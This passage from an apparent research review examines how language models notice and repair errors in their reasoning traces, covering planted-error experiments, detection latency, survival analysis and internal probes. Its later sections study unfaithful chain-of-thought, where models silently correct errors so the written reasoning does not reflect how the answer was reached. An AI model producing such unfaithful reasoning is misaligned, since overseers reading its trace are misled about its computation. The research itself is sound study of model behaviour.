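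The results for reversed operators, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, are less consistent with a constant chance of detection at each step. In three-step solutions, an error at the last step reduced accuracy by 59% relative to the original. If the chance of detection were constant, an error at step 2 would reduce accuracy by 35%, but the reduction was only 19%. Detection of these errors may depend on something besides how much of the solution remains.

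The paper's appendix also weakens the case. It reports drops of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for changed numbers at steps 2, 3 and 4, so position made almost no difference. The appendix does not explain why these results differ from the main ones.

Von Recum and colleagues found that early disturbances tended to do more harm than late ones, although the models usually recovered from both. Their reasoning models wrote long traces, so a disturbance 90% of the way through still left room to recover. By then, the model may also have already worked out the answer. In a four-step solution, however, an error in the last step usually changes the answer.

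Late-stage fragility does not contradict Levelt's finding that speakers repaired more of their colour errors at the end of a phrase. Levelt counted repairs, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy the model lost, which depends on whether it detected the error, how much text remained and whether the answer relied on the wrong value. The positions also differ, because a speaker who finishes a phrase usually starts another and still has time for a repair, while almost nothing follows the last step of a solution. A model could detect errors most often at the end of each sentence and still lose the most accuracy through errors in its final step.

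To test models for Levelt's effect, a researcher would plant the same wrong value early or late in a sentence, always in the middle of a solution, and count markers in a fixed-length window after it. To test late-stage fragility, the researcher would vary the step containing the error but keep the remaining work constant, for example by adding steps to the problem after a late error.

### Matching the items

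Comparisons between types of error are easily confounded, for example by differences in difficulty. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal drew 100 problems separately for each kind of alteration. Starting from correct openings, Ministral 3B solved 80% of the arithmetic set and 99% of the set for irrelevant additions, so the problems or the openings evidently differed before anyone altered them.

Some errors are also easier to spot than others. One of their planted errors reads "40 − 7 = $89", which looks wrong at a glance, while 17 × 24 = 398 looks reasonable until someone does the multiplication. If a study's calculation errors are absurd and its misread premises are subtle, the measured catch rates will reflect how obvious the errors are as much as their type.

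Longer traces contain more errors, more markers and more opportunities to correct an early mistake, and models tend to write them for harder problems. Dividing the number of markers by the number of tokens only partly controls for these differences. It is better to measure noticing within a fixed window after each error, and to compare correction rates among errors with equal amounts of work remaining.

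Matched items deal with all three confounds. The researcher writes several versions of one step, each with a different type of error, and keeps everything else the same. Suppose a problem asks for the number of tins in 24 boxes of 17, plus 12 loose tins:

| Version | Planted step |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | "There are 24 boxes, and 17 × 24 = 408." |
| Calculation error | "There are 24 boxes, and 17 × 24 = 391." |
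| Copying error | "There are 24 boxes, and 17 × 23 = 391." |
| Misread premise | "There are 23 boxes, and 17 × 23 = 391." |

All three errors put the same wrong number in the same place and, if the model doesn't correct them, lead to the same wrong answer, 403. They differ in what the model has to do to find them: multiply, compare two numbers in the sentence, or look back at the problem. All three share the false-alarm rate measured on the correct version, so any difference in d' comes from the hit rates.

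The text before the planted step should keep the model's own wording. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, expressions of doubt fell to 7.6% of the sentences that followed, about half the normal rate, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. Tidying that text by hand could make a model seem less able to detect errors than it is.

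The analysis should compare versions within each problem. Twenty continuations of one problem tend to resemble one another, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole problems, as Kou and colleagues do. Invalid inferences, wrong facts and wrong plans each need their own correct version for comparison, because they seldom fit into the same sentence as a multiplication error.

Researchers can group natural errors after they occur, though they can't design them in this way. They would compare errors of the same type that have similar amounts of text after them, and separate chance slips from errors that recur when the model rewrites the step.

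## Measuring how long detection takes

A hit rate measures how often a model reacts to an error within a fixed window, but not how soon. The delay matters because each step before the reaction can build on the error. If a model detects a multiplication error ten steps later rather than immediately, it may have to replace eleven numbers instead of one.

### Two intervals in a trace

Both intervals that researchers time in speech have counterparts in text. Detection latency runs from the error to the first sign that it was detected, and correction latency runs from that sign to the corrected value. In the trace that gave 17 × 24 as 398, one sentence separated the error from "Wait", and the model then wrote four words and symbols before "408".

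The count should start at the end of the reparandum, as Levelt's count of syllables did. Some models write 398 as one token and others as three, so a count that started at the first wrong digit would differ between models just because of their tokenizers.

The first sign that a model has detected an error can be a marker, a remark that a result looks impossible, or a return to the faulty step. A silent correction has no such sign, so a researcher can record only the total distance from the error to the correct value. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts continuations after a planted error into three groups: the model corrects the error, carries it forward, or silently bypasses it and still reaches the right answer. Average detection latency covers only errors with a visible sign of detection, so a study should also report how many corrections were silent.

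After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" once every 79 tokens on average, so the word will soon follow almost any error by coincidence. Coders should therefore stop counting only at a marker where the model returns to the error. With planted pairs, they can also compare how quickly markers accumulate after the error and after the same point in the error-free version.

### Tokens, sentences, steps and computing time

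Tokens are the finest unit and the closest to a measure of computation. Words are easier to compare across models, and *The Shape of Overthinking* uses them for all its distances.

Sentences are easy to count, but their length can change with training. Kou and colleagues found that in OLMo-3, sentences that opened with "wait" shrank from 11.8 to 6.1 words during reinforcement learning.

Measuring delay in steps suits the way errors spread, because each step can build on the one before, but steps have no standard size. *The Shape of Overthinking* treats every line of a trace as a segment, and its median lengths imply about 22 words per line. For the computer-using agents that Duan and colleagues studied, a step is one action together with any reasoning the agent records for it. A delay of two steps therefore means something different in each study.

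Computing time in seconds depends more on the server than on the model. A count of internal computation steps is more stable, and for some models it is the only usable measure. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason through repeated internal steps instead of written text. It counts a reversal when one answer leads for at least three steps, and a different answer later leads for at least three and becomes final. In one version of the model, 32% of cases contained a reversal. All of these reversals would have a latency of zero if measured in written tokens.

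Latency in tokens or steps is better understood as the amount of text a model wrote before it reacted, and it isn't equivalent to a time in milliseconds. If a speaker breaks off 181 ms after an error begins, noticing the error and stopping took at most 181 ms. When a model corrects a number 40 tokens after writing it, that doesn't mean detection needed 40 rounds of computation, because the contradiction that exposed the error may not have appeared until the 39th token. Researchers should report latency in both words and steps, and define what counts as a step.

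### Markers and internal signals

A model's internal activity can change before it writes a marker. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) describes a measure of Qwen3-8B's internal activity that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. The measure drops sharply just before the model writes a marker such as "Wait" or "Actually".

Suppose such a signal changes 5 tokens after an error and the marker appears 40 tokens after the error. Both delays are worth reporting, because the first alone would make the model seem quick to correct itself and the second alone would make it seem slow to register the error. The 35-token gap between them is also worth reporting, since it shows how long the model kept writing after the signal changed.

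Internal latency also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is low enough, the signal will cross it soon after every error, but also after most correct steps. Researchers should choose a threshold that gives a fixed false-alarm rate on error-free twins, and report that rate. They also need to align the traces on the error. Jiang and colleagues aligned theirs on the backtracking phrase, so their result shows that the drop precedes the phrase, but not how long after an error the drop occurs. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar order of events in 146 self-corrections under steering, and warn that an earlier change need not cause a later one.

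### Errors that the model never repairs

An average latency covers only repaired errors, which can make a poor detector look fast. Suppose coders find 100 errors in a set of traces. The model repairs 30 of them in the next step, and 10 traces then end with their errors still in place. Of the remaining 60 errors, the model repairs 12 in the second step and none later. The mean latency among repairs is

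(30 × 1 + 12 × 2) ÷ 42 = 1.29 steps

This seems quick, yet the model repaired only 42% of its errors.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event, keeps the unrepaired errors in the calculation. It starts from the hazard, the chance of a repair at each step among the errors that are still open:

| Step after the error | Errors still open | Repaired | Hazard | Traces that end before the next step |
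| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 12 | 20% | not needed |
| 3 and later | 48 | 0 | 0% | not needed |

The best-known method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the chances of remaining unrepaired. It treats the 10 ended traces as merely unobserved, like patients who move away during a trial:

1 − (0.70 × 0.80) = 44%

The extra two percentage points come from assuming that the model would have repaired the errors in those 10 traces at the same 20% rate as the others, which would add two repairs. But the model finished those traces without correcting the errors, so their outcomes are known. Ending a trace is a competing outcome because it rules out a later repair. The appropriate measure is the cumulative incidence, which counts only the repairs that took place. It is 30% in the first step plus 20% of the 60% still open in the second, or 42%.

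The 44% is an estimate of the share of errors the model would have repaired if no trace had ended after the first step. This could be useful for comparing models that stop at different points, but it is not the share the model actually repaired.

Traces that hit a length limit are different, because the model might have repaired the error if it had continued. At a sampling temperature of 0.6, 29.1% of responses from the final OLMo-3 model reached the limit that Kou and colleagues set. Treating such traces as unobserved is reasonable only if they resemble the rest, but a model that keeps repeating the same reasoning is more likely to reach the limit. If the limit had cut off all 10 traces in the example, the eventual repair rate could be anywhere from 42% to 52%. A study should therefore record why each trace ended and report the range of possible repair rates.

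Runs that end before the error is detected also distort the average latency. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails with probability b. In the paper's example, errors arise with probability 0.03 per step and b is 0.05. Increasing r from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

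The same model works for traces if b is the chance at each step that the trace ends with the error in place. An error then stays open for 1/(r + b) steps on average, whether it is repaired or the trace ends first, and the language model repairs a share r/(r + b) of its errors.

| Chance of repair per step (r) | Chance of ending per step (b) | Share repaired | Mean latency among repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
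| 0.25 | 0.05 | 83% | 3.3 steps |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 2.0 steps |

In both rows, the model is equally likely to repair an open error at each step. Shorter traces make the average repair look faster because they end before the slow repairs can happen. Comparing mean latencies would therefore favour the model that stops early and leaves more errors uncorrected.

### Where models break off

Levelt tested his main interruption rule, that speakers stop as soon as they notice trouble, by looking at where they stopped. Of the 542 interruptions during or right after the reparandum, 142 (26%) fell inside a word, compared with 13% of later interruptions.

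Models, by contrast, usually put "wait" at the start of a sentence. In OLMo-3, the word opened its sentence in 89.6% of cases before reinforcement learning and 89.4% after. The share was 94.8% in QwQ-32B, 88.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and between 90.0% and 97.4% in gpt-oss-120b, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Levelt's. He recorded where speakers stopped, whatever they said next, while Kou and colleagues recorded the position of one word, which often appears where there is no repair. A search for "wait" would also miss the cut-off in "17 × 24 = 398, no, 408". A marker at the start of a sentence doesn't always mean a delay either, because the result of a calculation often comes last in its sentence. In "17 × 24 = 398. Wait", only a full stop separates the marker from the error.

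When the sentence does continue past the error, there are three possible reasons why the marker comes only at the next sentence:

- Late detection: the model doesn't register the error until the sentence is complete.
- Postponed interruption: the model registers the error earlier but keeps writing, which gives it more computation before it has to produce a replacement.
- Learned punctuation: the model registers the error earlier, but in its training data "wait" nearly always opened a sentence, so it writes the word there.

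The training history of OLMo-3 suggests that the model learned to use "wait" as a kind of punctuation. The word first became common after the stage that introduced reasoning traces, and at that point it already opened its sentence in 88.6% of cases. That share barely changed during reinforcement learning, although the word became more than twice as frequent and better at separating errors from correct steps. Some training formats dictate where a correction begins. Wu and colleagues put the admission of a mistake in its own step, and *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to write an error-detection step followed by a fixed step. Models trained this way learn to break off between steps, however early they detect an error.

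This evidence is indirect, since it doesn't show when OLMo-3 registered its errors. An experiment could separate the explanations as follows:

1. Plant the same wrong result in sentences that run on for different lengths, such as "17 × 24 = 398." and "17 × 24 = 398, which is the number of tins in the boxes." Make an error-free twin of each.
2. At every token after the result, record an internal signal and the probability that the model assigns to breaking off, for example with a dash or "no". The model may consider breaking off long before it does so, and its probabilities can reveal this.
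3. Train two copies of the model on the same corrections. In one copy's training text, the corrections open a new sentence. In the other's, they break into the current one.
4. Test both copies on new planted errors and compare their sensitivity (d') and the share of replacements that are right.

| Explanation | Internal signal | Copy trained to break off mid-sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late detection | changes only at or after the end of the sentence | breaks off almost as often after correct results as after errors |
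| Postponed interruption | changes in mid-sentence | tells errors from correct results, but gives more wrong replacements |
| Learned punctuation | changes in mid-sentence | tells errors from correct results, and its replacements are as good as the other copy's |

Training might change how well a model detects errors, not just where it breaks off, so the comparison needs two trained copies rather than a trained copy and the original. The internal signal also has to respond to errors in general. If researchers fitted it to the moments just before "wait", it might detect only that a sentence is about to end.

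Models that can erase text offer another comparison because they don't need a marker to correct themselves. *Reviser* (2026) describes small models that write and edit by moving a cursor. The versions trained to correct themselves deleted text 0.026 to 0.033 times per new token, or about once every 30 to 38 tokens. The deleted tokens were mostly unlikely ones, with a median probability of 0.002 according to GPT-2, an older language model, compared with 0.085 for the tokens they kept. These models can remove a wrong word without waiting for the next sentence, but their editing behavior is also learned from training data, which contained 0.046 deletions per token. To measure latency in these models, researchers need the log of edits, because the finished text no longer contains the deleted errors.

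### Lags measured so far

Few measured distributions of detection latency exist for current models, and the most detailed come from agents, which get feedback from the screen after each action. Duan and colleagues counted the steps from error to recovery for 600 recovered errors in desktop and browser tasks and 66 in a separate set of web tasks. The median was two steps in the first set and three in the second, with maximums of 78 and 48. When the agent visibly recognised its error, recognition usually took about one step, while the number of steps from recognition to recovery varied more. Among errors in the first set that the agent recognised and went on to fix, 73.3% were fixed within two steps of recognition.

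These durations exclude errors that the agents never fixed, which were 45.2% of the errors in the first set and 67.2% in the second. Models with the same median recovery time can therefore differ in how often they recover. Of the three models tested on the first set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%, but all three had a median recovery time of two steps on the tasks they shared.

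Most published timings for reasoning traces don't measure how long detection takes. *The Shape of Overthinking* reports how far into a trace the first backtrack comes. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the median position of the first moderately strong backtrack was about 2,500 words in correct traces and 3,500 in wrong ones. The study doesn't locate the errors, so the delay between an error and the backtrack is unknown; a backtrack at word 3,500 could respond to a mistake at word 3,490.

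Missing events may also distort the comparison between correct and wrong traces. Only 77–80% of the correct traces contained such a backtrack, compared with 98–99% of the wrong ones. If the medians exclude traces without one, the point by which half of all correct traces had backtracked would be later than 2,500 words, and the gap between the groups would be smaller.

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) applies survival analysis to traces from 14 models, but it measures when the first error occurs, most often at steps 3 to 5, and not how long detection takes. Experiments with planted errors could show how long repair takes, but they have generally used a single window, such as two sentences or the next step, so each result gives only one point on a detection curve. Researchers could fill in the curve by letting the continuations run longer and reporting the share of errors noticed within,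 for example, one, two, five and ten sentences, alongside the same figures for the error-free versions.

### How fast an external checker can be

A program that checks the text as the model writes it provides a benchmark for detection speed. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes one for symbolic mathematics. While the model continues to write, the program tests numerically whether the two sides of each completed equation agree. If they disagree, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step, adds a note beginning with "Wait" that gives the mismatch, and lets the model continue.

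| Model | Mean tokens discarded | Answers with an intervention | Accuracy without checker | Accuracy with checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.4 | 41.5% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.1 | 53.1% | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.6 | 21.8% | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Each check took 22–25 ms of processor time. The number of discarded tokens also depends on how fast the model generates text. In 25 ms, a model generates 2.5 tokens at 100 tokens per second and 10 tokens at 400 tokens per second. The average for Qwen3-4B is uncertain, with a reported spread of ±11.0 tokens.

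The count of discarded tokens starts at the end of the faulty step, so a model that opened its next step with "Wait" would score zero. When models notice an error in the next sentence, they are therefore about as fast as the checker, and they have more to gain from catching more errors than from catching them sooner. The checker's average has the same weakness as a model's, since it covers only the errors the checker caught. The checker tests each equation in isolation, so it misses misread premises, unsuitable methods and mistakes in prose.

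Early detection doesn't guarantee a repair either. Among answers in which the checker found a fault, prompted corrections raised accuracy by 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points.

### Misplacing the first mistake

Latencies measured on natural errors are only as accurate as the labels for where the errors began. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, the automated judge found the exact step of the first error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and came within one step of it in 94. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but if most repairs come after one or two steps, a one-step labeling error can double a latency or reduce it to zero.

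In the example of 100 errors, the model repaired 30 in the next step. Suppose the judge places 9 of these errors one step later than they occurred, so that each seems to occur in the same step as its repair. If the researcher records their latency as zero, the mean falls from 1.29 to 1.07 steps. If the researcher discards them as impossible, the repair rate falls from 42% to 36% (33 of 91).

Errors also cluster, which makes it easier to measure latency from the wrong one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models made an error in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and in 8.9% of those that followed an error. Latency should be measured from the earliest error that the repair corrects, and later mistakes that follow from that error should not restart the count.

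Here too, coders should mark errors before looking for repairs. Otherwise, a coder who has read "Wait, 17 × 24 is 408" may mark that multiplication as the error, even if the model first went wrong by misreading the number of boxes. Researchers can then recalculate the results with every error moved one step earlier and one step later. If a difference between two models disappears under either shift, researchers need to plant errors at known positions to establish which model detects them faster.

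## Covert repairs and the faithfulness of written reasoning

Researchers can count and time a repair only if some part of it appears in the text. But a model might drop a wrong number before writing it, or write a wrong number and later continue from the right one without comment. Many researchers take the second case as evidence that the written reasoning didn't produce the answer.

### Three meanings of "covert"

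| What happens | Example | What a reader sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hesitation with no change | "The product is 408. Wait, 17 × 24 … yes, 408." | doubt but no error |
| Internal change | the model's computation first favours 398, then the model writes "408" | neither doubt nor error |
| Silent correction | "17 × 24 = 398. Adding 12 gives 420." | an error but no doubt |

A covert repair in speech happens before the speaker says anything wrong. Its counterpart in a language model is an internal change. When a speaker hesitated, Levelt could only presume that a covert repair had happened. A hesitation in a reasoning trace is even weaker evidence, because training can make a model write "wait" when nothing has gone wrong.

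A silent correction differs from a covert repair in speech because the error has already appeared. If a speaker calls a blue dot pink and then continues "from the blue dot", a listener who has the drawing can hear the mistake. Levelt, who checked every colour name, would presumably have counted it as uncorrected. Only the process of correcting it is hidden. Studies should therefore count silent corrections among the errors a model made, and covert repairs, if they can find any, among the errors it avoided.

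### Reading errors from internal activity

Researchers use probes to look for internal changes. As a model processes a token, it passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which updates the list. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the model's next answer will be wrong. If the probe succeeds on examples it hasn't seen, the numbers contain that information in a form that a simple program can extract.

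In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the small open model Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and recorded its activity at the equals sign, just before the answer. They chose 800 sums, half of which the model got right. One set of probes predicted the first digit the model was about to write, with about 92% accuracy in the last layers. Another set predicted the first digit of the correct answer with over 90% accuracy, even though the model often wrote a different one. Using both kinds of information, the researchers could predict with over 90% accuracy whether the model's first digit would be wrong.

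A probe might produce the right answer by adding the two numbers itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5 of the model's 26 layers. The digits of both numbers could be decoded there with 88–100% accuracy, but the correct answer could be decoded only in much later layers. This suggests the probes were probably not adding, although later layers may hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the model has partial, noisy information about the right answer but fails to turn it into output.

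They then applied a detector trained on plain sums to 685 steps from school word problems. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. If about half of the 685 steps were wrong, as the paper's description of its data suggests, the detector caught about half of the errors and flagged about 6% of the correct steps. Errors are much rarer in ordinary reasoning. If only 5% of steps were wrong, the same detector would flag more than two correct steps for every wrong one.

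The model itself could do little with this information. When the researchers told it that a flagged step looked suspicious and had it redo the step, it fixed 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%). None of the other messages they tried did better. When they told it more forcefully that the step was wrong, it fixed 16 errors and got one of the 22 correct steps wrong.

Other probes detect errors after the model has written them. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Their best probes classified reasoning steps as right or wrong with up to 85% accuracy, using the activity of a single head at the end of each step. The correct steps came from published solutions and GPT-4o wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may account for some of this accuracy.

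Chen and colleagues combined the most informative heads into a score. Using it to choose among several candidate steps raised LLaMA2-13B's accuracy on school word problems from 39.9% to 42.8%. The gain shows that the score is useful, but a program outside the model chose the steps. When they instead had a smaller model revise its own low-scoring steps, its average accuracy over five test sets rose only from 53.3% to 53.7%.

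A probe may also be detecting that a problem is hard, rather than that the reasoning contains an error. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports probes that separate traces with wrong answers from traces with right ones. Their AUROC is 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong trace gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one 95% of the time (chance is 50%). The AUROC is already 0.79 at the first reasoning step, before the text contains any error to repair.

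### Why a readable error signal is not a repair

A successful probe shows that a researcher can read a signal, but not that the model uses it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), five models reasoned from context that contained an error without any warning. Probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, but their scores didn't predict whether an error would reach the final answer. The researchers had predicted that a signal lasting over several reasoning steps would separate the outcomes better than a brief peak, but it didn't. When the models reasoned step by step, the probes worked just as well, yet accuracy on the problems with errors fell to 1.2%.

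Attempts to change behaviour through such signals have mostly failed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study in which steering two models along the direction found by a correctness probe didn't consistently raise accuracy. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes 11,556 steered continuations in which steering along a single direction had no more effect than steering along a random one. A combination of eight directions did better, and at the strongest setting it changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed a planted error.

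*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* concludes from four failed interventions that the signal is only diagnostic. One intervention, activation patching, copied activity from correct traces into wrong ones, which made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero. This is weak evidence about the signal, because a model that can't write coherently can't correct an error by any means. Tsui's steering experiment showed that some internal differences do affect correction, although the pattern he used reflects both the error and whose text contains it.

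The labels used to train a probe can also inflate its accuracy. In the continuation study, a probe trained on labels from a keyword rule sorted the model's behaviour into three types with 99.9% accuracy. Accuracy on the same model activity fell to 75.0% after the researchers replaced those labels with ones from a model judge. The keyword rule's labels had depended so heavily on the kind of error planted that the probe could score well by recognising the kind of error.

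There is a further difficulty even when the model does use the information. Suppose a probe reads 398 in the middle layers and the model then writes 408. This looks like a repair, but the model may simply have been partway through the calculation. When a speaker names a picture of a cat, "dog" is also somewhat active, and nobody concludes that the speaker nearly said "dog". To show a covert repair, a researcher would have to establish that the model was going to write 398 and that an error signal prevented it. An experiment could work like this:

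1. Train one probe to read the value that each layer favours and another to read the error signal.
2. Find new sums where the middle layers favour a wrong value, the error signal rises, and the model then writes the right value.
3. Run those sums again, and remove the error signal at the layer where it rises.
4. Count how often the model now writes the particular wrong value that the first probe had read.
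5. Repeat the test with a random change of the same size, and with sums where the middle layers favoured the right value from the start.

If the signal prevented the error, removing it should bring back 398 specifically, while the random change should not. Removing the signal should also do little harm to the sums that needed no repair, which would rule out general damage to the model's arithmetic. Both controls matter because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, interventions on internal activity can have unintended effects on meaning.

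A negative result would be harder to interpret. Later components often compensate for a missing one, an effect also called self-repair in neural network research, and this could hide the loss of a signal the model normally uses. None of the probing studies described here reports the full set of tests. They show that models carry information about errors, but not whether models make covert repairs.

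### What counts as faithful reasoning

Researchers can detect silent corrections without a probe because the error and the correct value both appear in the text. They study these corrections mainly to test faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

Barez and colleagues give four requirements for faithful written reasoning. Each written step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the reasoning, and the text should disclose every important cause. The reasoning should also be sound, though they apply this last one less strictly because a model may really have reasoned badly. In their view, a silent correction always breaks the first, third and fourth requirements. Their example is a model that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, when it should be 13, and later adds 13 to the other two sides without comment.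 Someone who followed the written steps would not arrive at the model's answer.

Other studies use "faithful" differently. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, call a text faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for its conclusion, which a reader can judge without knowing anything about the computation. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about supplied documents, tests whether each step is faithful to the documents. Of its traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In some, the model relied on facts it already knew, and in others a later step corrected the earlier one. A step can contradict a document and still accurately record how the model reasoned, so that percentage doesn't measure faithfulness to the model's own reasoning.

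### Faithful and unfaithful recovery

The distinction between open and silent recovery comes from Yee and colleagues. They argued that a right answer after a wrong step doesn't necessarily indicate unfaithful reasoning, because the model may have openly identified and corrected the error. They took correct solutions to school word problems by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, changed a number in each and had the same model continue. Three trained students then sorted the recoveries by hand, because the researchers couldn't build an accurate enough automatic method.

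A recovery counted as faithful if the model identified the error, openly redid the calculation, or stated the right value directly after the wrong one. It counted as unfaithful if the right value appeared later with no visible source, or if the text after the error was incoherent.

In the first experiment, they made each chosen number too large by either 1 or 101. These are the results on GSM8K, as percentages of all continuations:

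| Model | Faithful, error of 1 | Faithful, error of 101 | Unfaithful, error of 1 | Unfaithful, error of 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 50.7 | 81.1 | 28.4 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.7 | 1.8 | 65.0 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.6 | 7.0 | 29.2 | 72.3 |

All three models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones. GPT-4's increase came from open corrections, while the other two models' came mostly from silent recoveries.

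The second experiment replaced ten characters before the error with random ones to make the text look carelessly typed. On GSM8K, GPT-4's faithful recoveries rose from 51.8% to 69.2%, while Claude 3 Opus's unfaithful recoveries rose from 66.4% to 97.3%. An instruction to "notice and fix any mistakes" raised faithful recoveries in all three models, including from 3.2% to 15.9% for Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K. Because the models had been told to look for mistakes, these repairs were no longer spontaneous.

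The third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, compared recovery from different kinds of error. Across four sets of problems, the model recovered from 95–99% of copying errors, where the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and from 74–79% of calculation errors. When the wrong result of a calculation had already been repeated once, it recovered in only 26–54% of cases. Faithful recoveries fell from 58–73% for copying errors to 13–25% for these repeated calculation errors. Unfaithful recoveries showed no consistent change between the same two conditions, falling from 37% to 14% on GSM8K but rising from 30% to 41% on SVAMP, another set of word problems.

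Yee and colleagues conclude that faithful and unfaithful recoveries have distinct mechanisms. The two do respond differently, but they move in opposite directions partly because their rates cannot add up to more than 100%. When GPT-4's faithful recoveries reached 81.1% on GSM8K, its unfaithful recoveries had to fall from 28.4% to at most 18.9%, a drop of at least 9.5 points. They fell by 11.7 points. The same large errors also made one model comment more and another comment less. A single process that detects errors, followed by a separate tendency to mention them that varies between models, would also explain these results.

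Experiments with planted errors may overstate how often these behaviors occur. Yee and colleagues also examined 200 natural GPT-4 solutions with faulty reasoning and kept 74 after removing unclear cases. Only 7 of these contained calculation errors that spread, and another 6 skipped steps in a way that resembled unfaithful recovery.

### Silent corrections of natural errors

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for silent corrections without planting any errors. They call them restoration errors. Five models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each solved about 23,000 problems from public test sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then examined the solutions in several passes. It flagged the following shares of the correct solutions:

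| Set of problems | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 0% | 0.12% |
| MATH, competition problems | 0.44% | 2.07% |
| MMLU, mathematics and physics questions | 0.22% | 2.14% |

Arcuschin and colleagues nevertheless found no evidence of silent corrections beyond cases in which the models may have memorised the answers. Memorisation was possible because all the problems had been public before the models' training ended.

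Their evidence for memorisation is thin, as they admit. It consists of two examples in which models recalled details of problems from the Putnam competition, which isn't one of the three sets. Memorisation would also not make a trace more faithful. If a model had memorised the answer and wrote a faulty derivation around it, the text would not show where the answer really came from. But memorisation would remove the evidence that the model had detected and repaired an error.

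The published examples also suggest that some flagged cases aren't silent corrections. In one, DeepSeek-V3 calculated the price of a banana as −60 dollars, remarked that a price can't be negative and that the problem must contain a mistake, and continued with 60, which is an open repair. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached the right number of plants through a muddled reading of the problem and never corrected anything. Other examples fit the description of a silent correction better. GPT-4o wrote y = 2 × y for the bananas left in a basket, and two steps later used y = 2 × 70 without comment.

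The percentages are low partly because they are shares of all correct solutions, most of which contain no error. A model could therefore silently correct a large share of its errors and still score below 1%. Arcuschin and colleagues measured how often readers would meet a silent correction, while Yee and colleagues measured how often a model makes one after an error, so their results are compatible. To settle the question of memorisation, researchers would need new problems with checkable steps, and a count of every error in the solutions.

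### Bypass, self-correction and error propagation

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports the largest of these experiments with planted errors. Jia and Mu took problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps, altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and had the model continue from there. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an operation. On the other tasks, they used verbal errors, such as ruling out the right option or confidently asserting a wrong one.

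Suppose that someone has 5 apples and buys 3, and the altered step says that she buys 7 and has 12. Jia and Mu distinguish three outcomes:

- Silent bypass: the model continues with 8 apples and ignores the altered step.
- Self-correction: the model writes that the problem says 3, not 7, and continues with 8.
- Error propagation: the model continues with 12 and gets the wrong answer.

The main experiment produced 21,238 continuations from Gemma 2 9B. The researchers repeated it on a smaller scale with Llama 3.1 8B and with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. A model judge, Claude Haiku, labelled the cases that a keyword rule couldn't settle. These are the percentages for each task, where MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions and BBH of harder reasoning puzzles:

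| Model | Task | Accuracy without planted errors | Error propagation | Self-correction | Silent bypass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 94.5 |
| | MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 | 36.3 | 41.5 |
| | BBH | 57.9 | 40.9 | 21.7 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55.3 | 12.4 | 7.8 | 79.7 |
| | MMLU | 40.8 | 62.8 | 29.8 | 7.5 |
| | BBH | 40.1 | 65.5 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | GSM8K | 38.5 | 5.1 | 10.9 | 83.9 |
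| | MMLU | 52.4 | 2.7 | 46.0 | 51.3 |
| | BBH | 20.2 | 16.8 | 42.3 | 41.0 |

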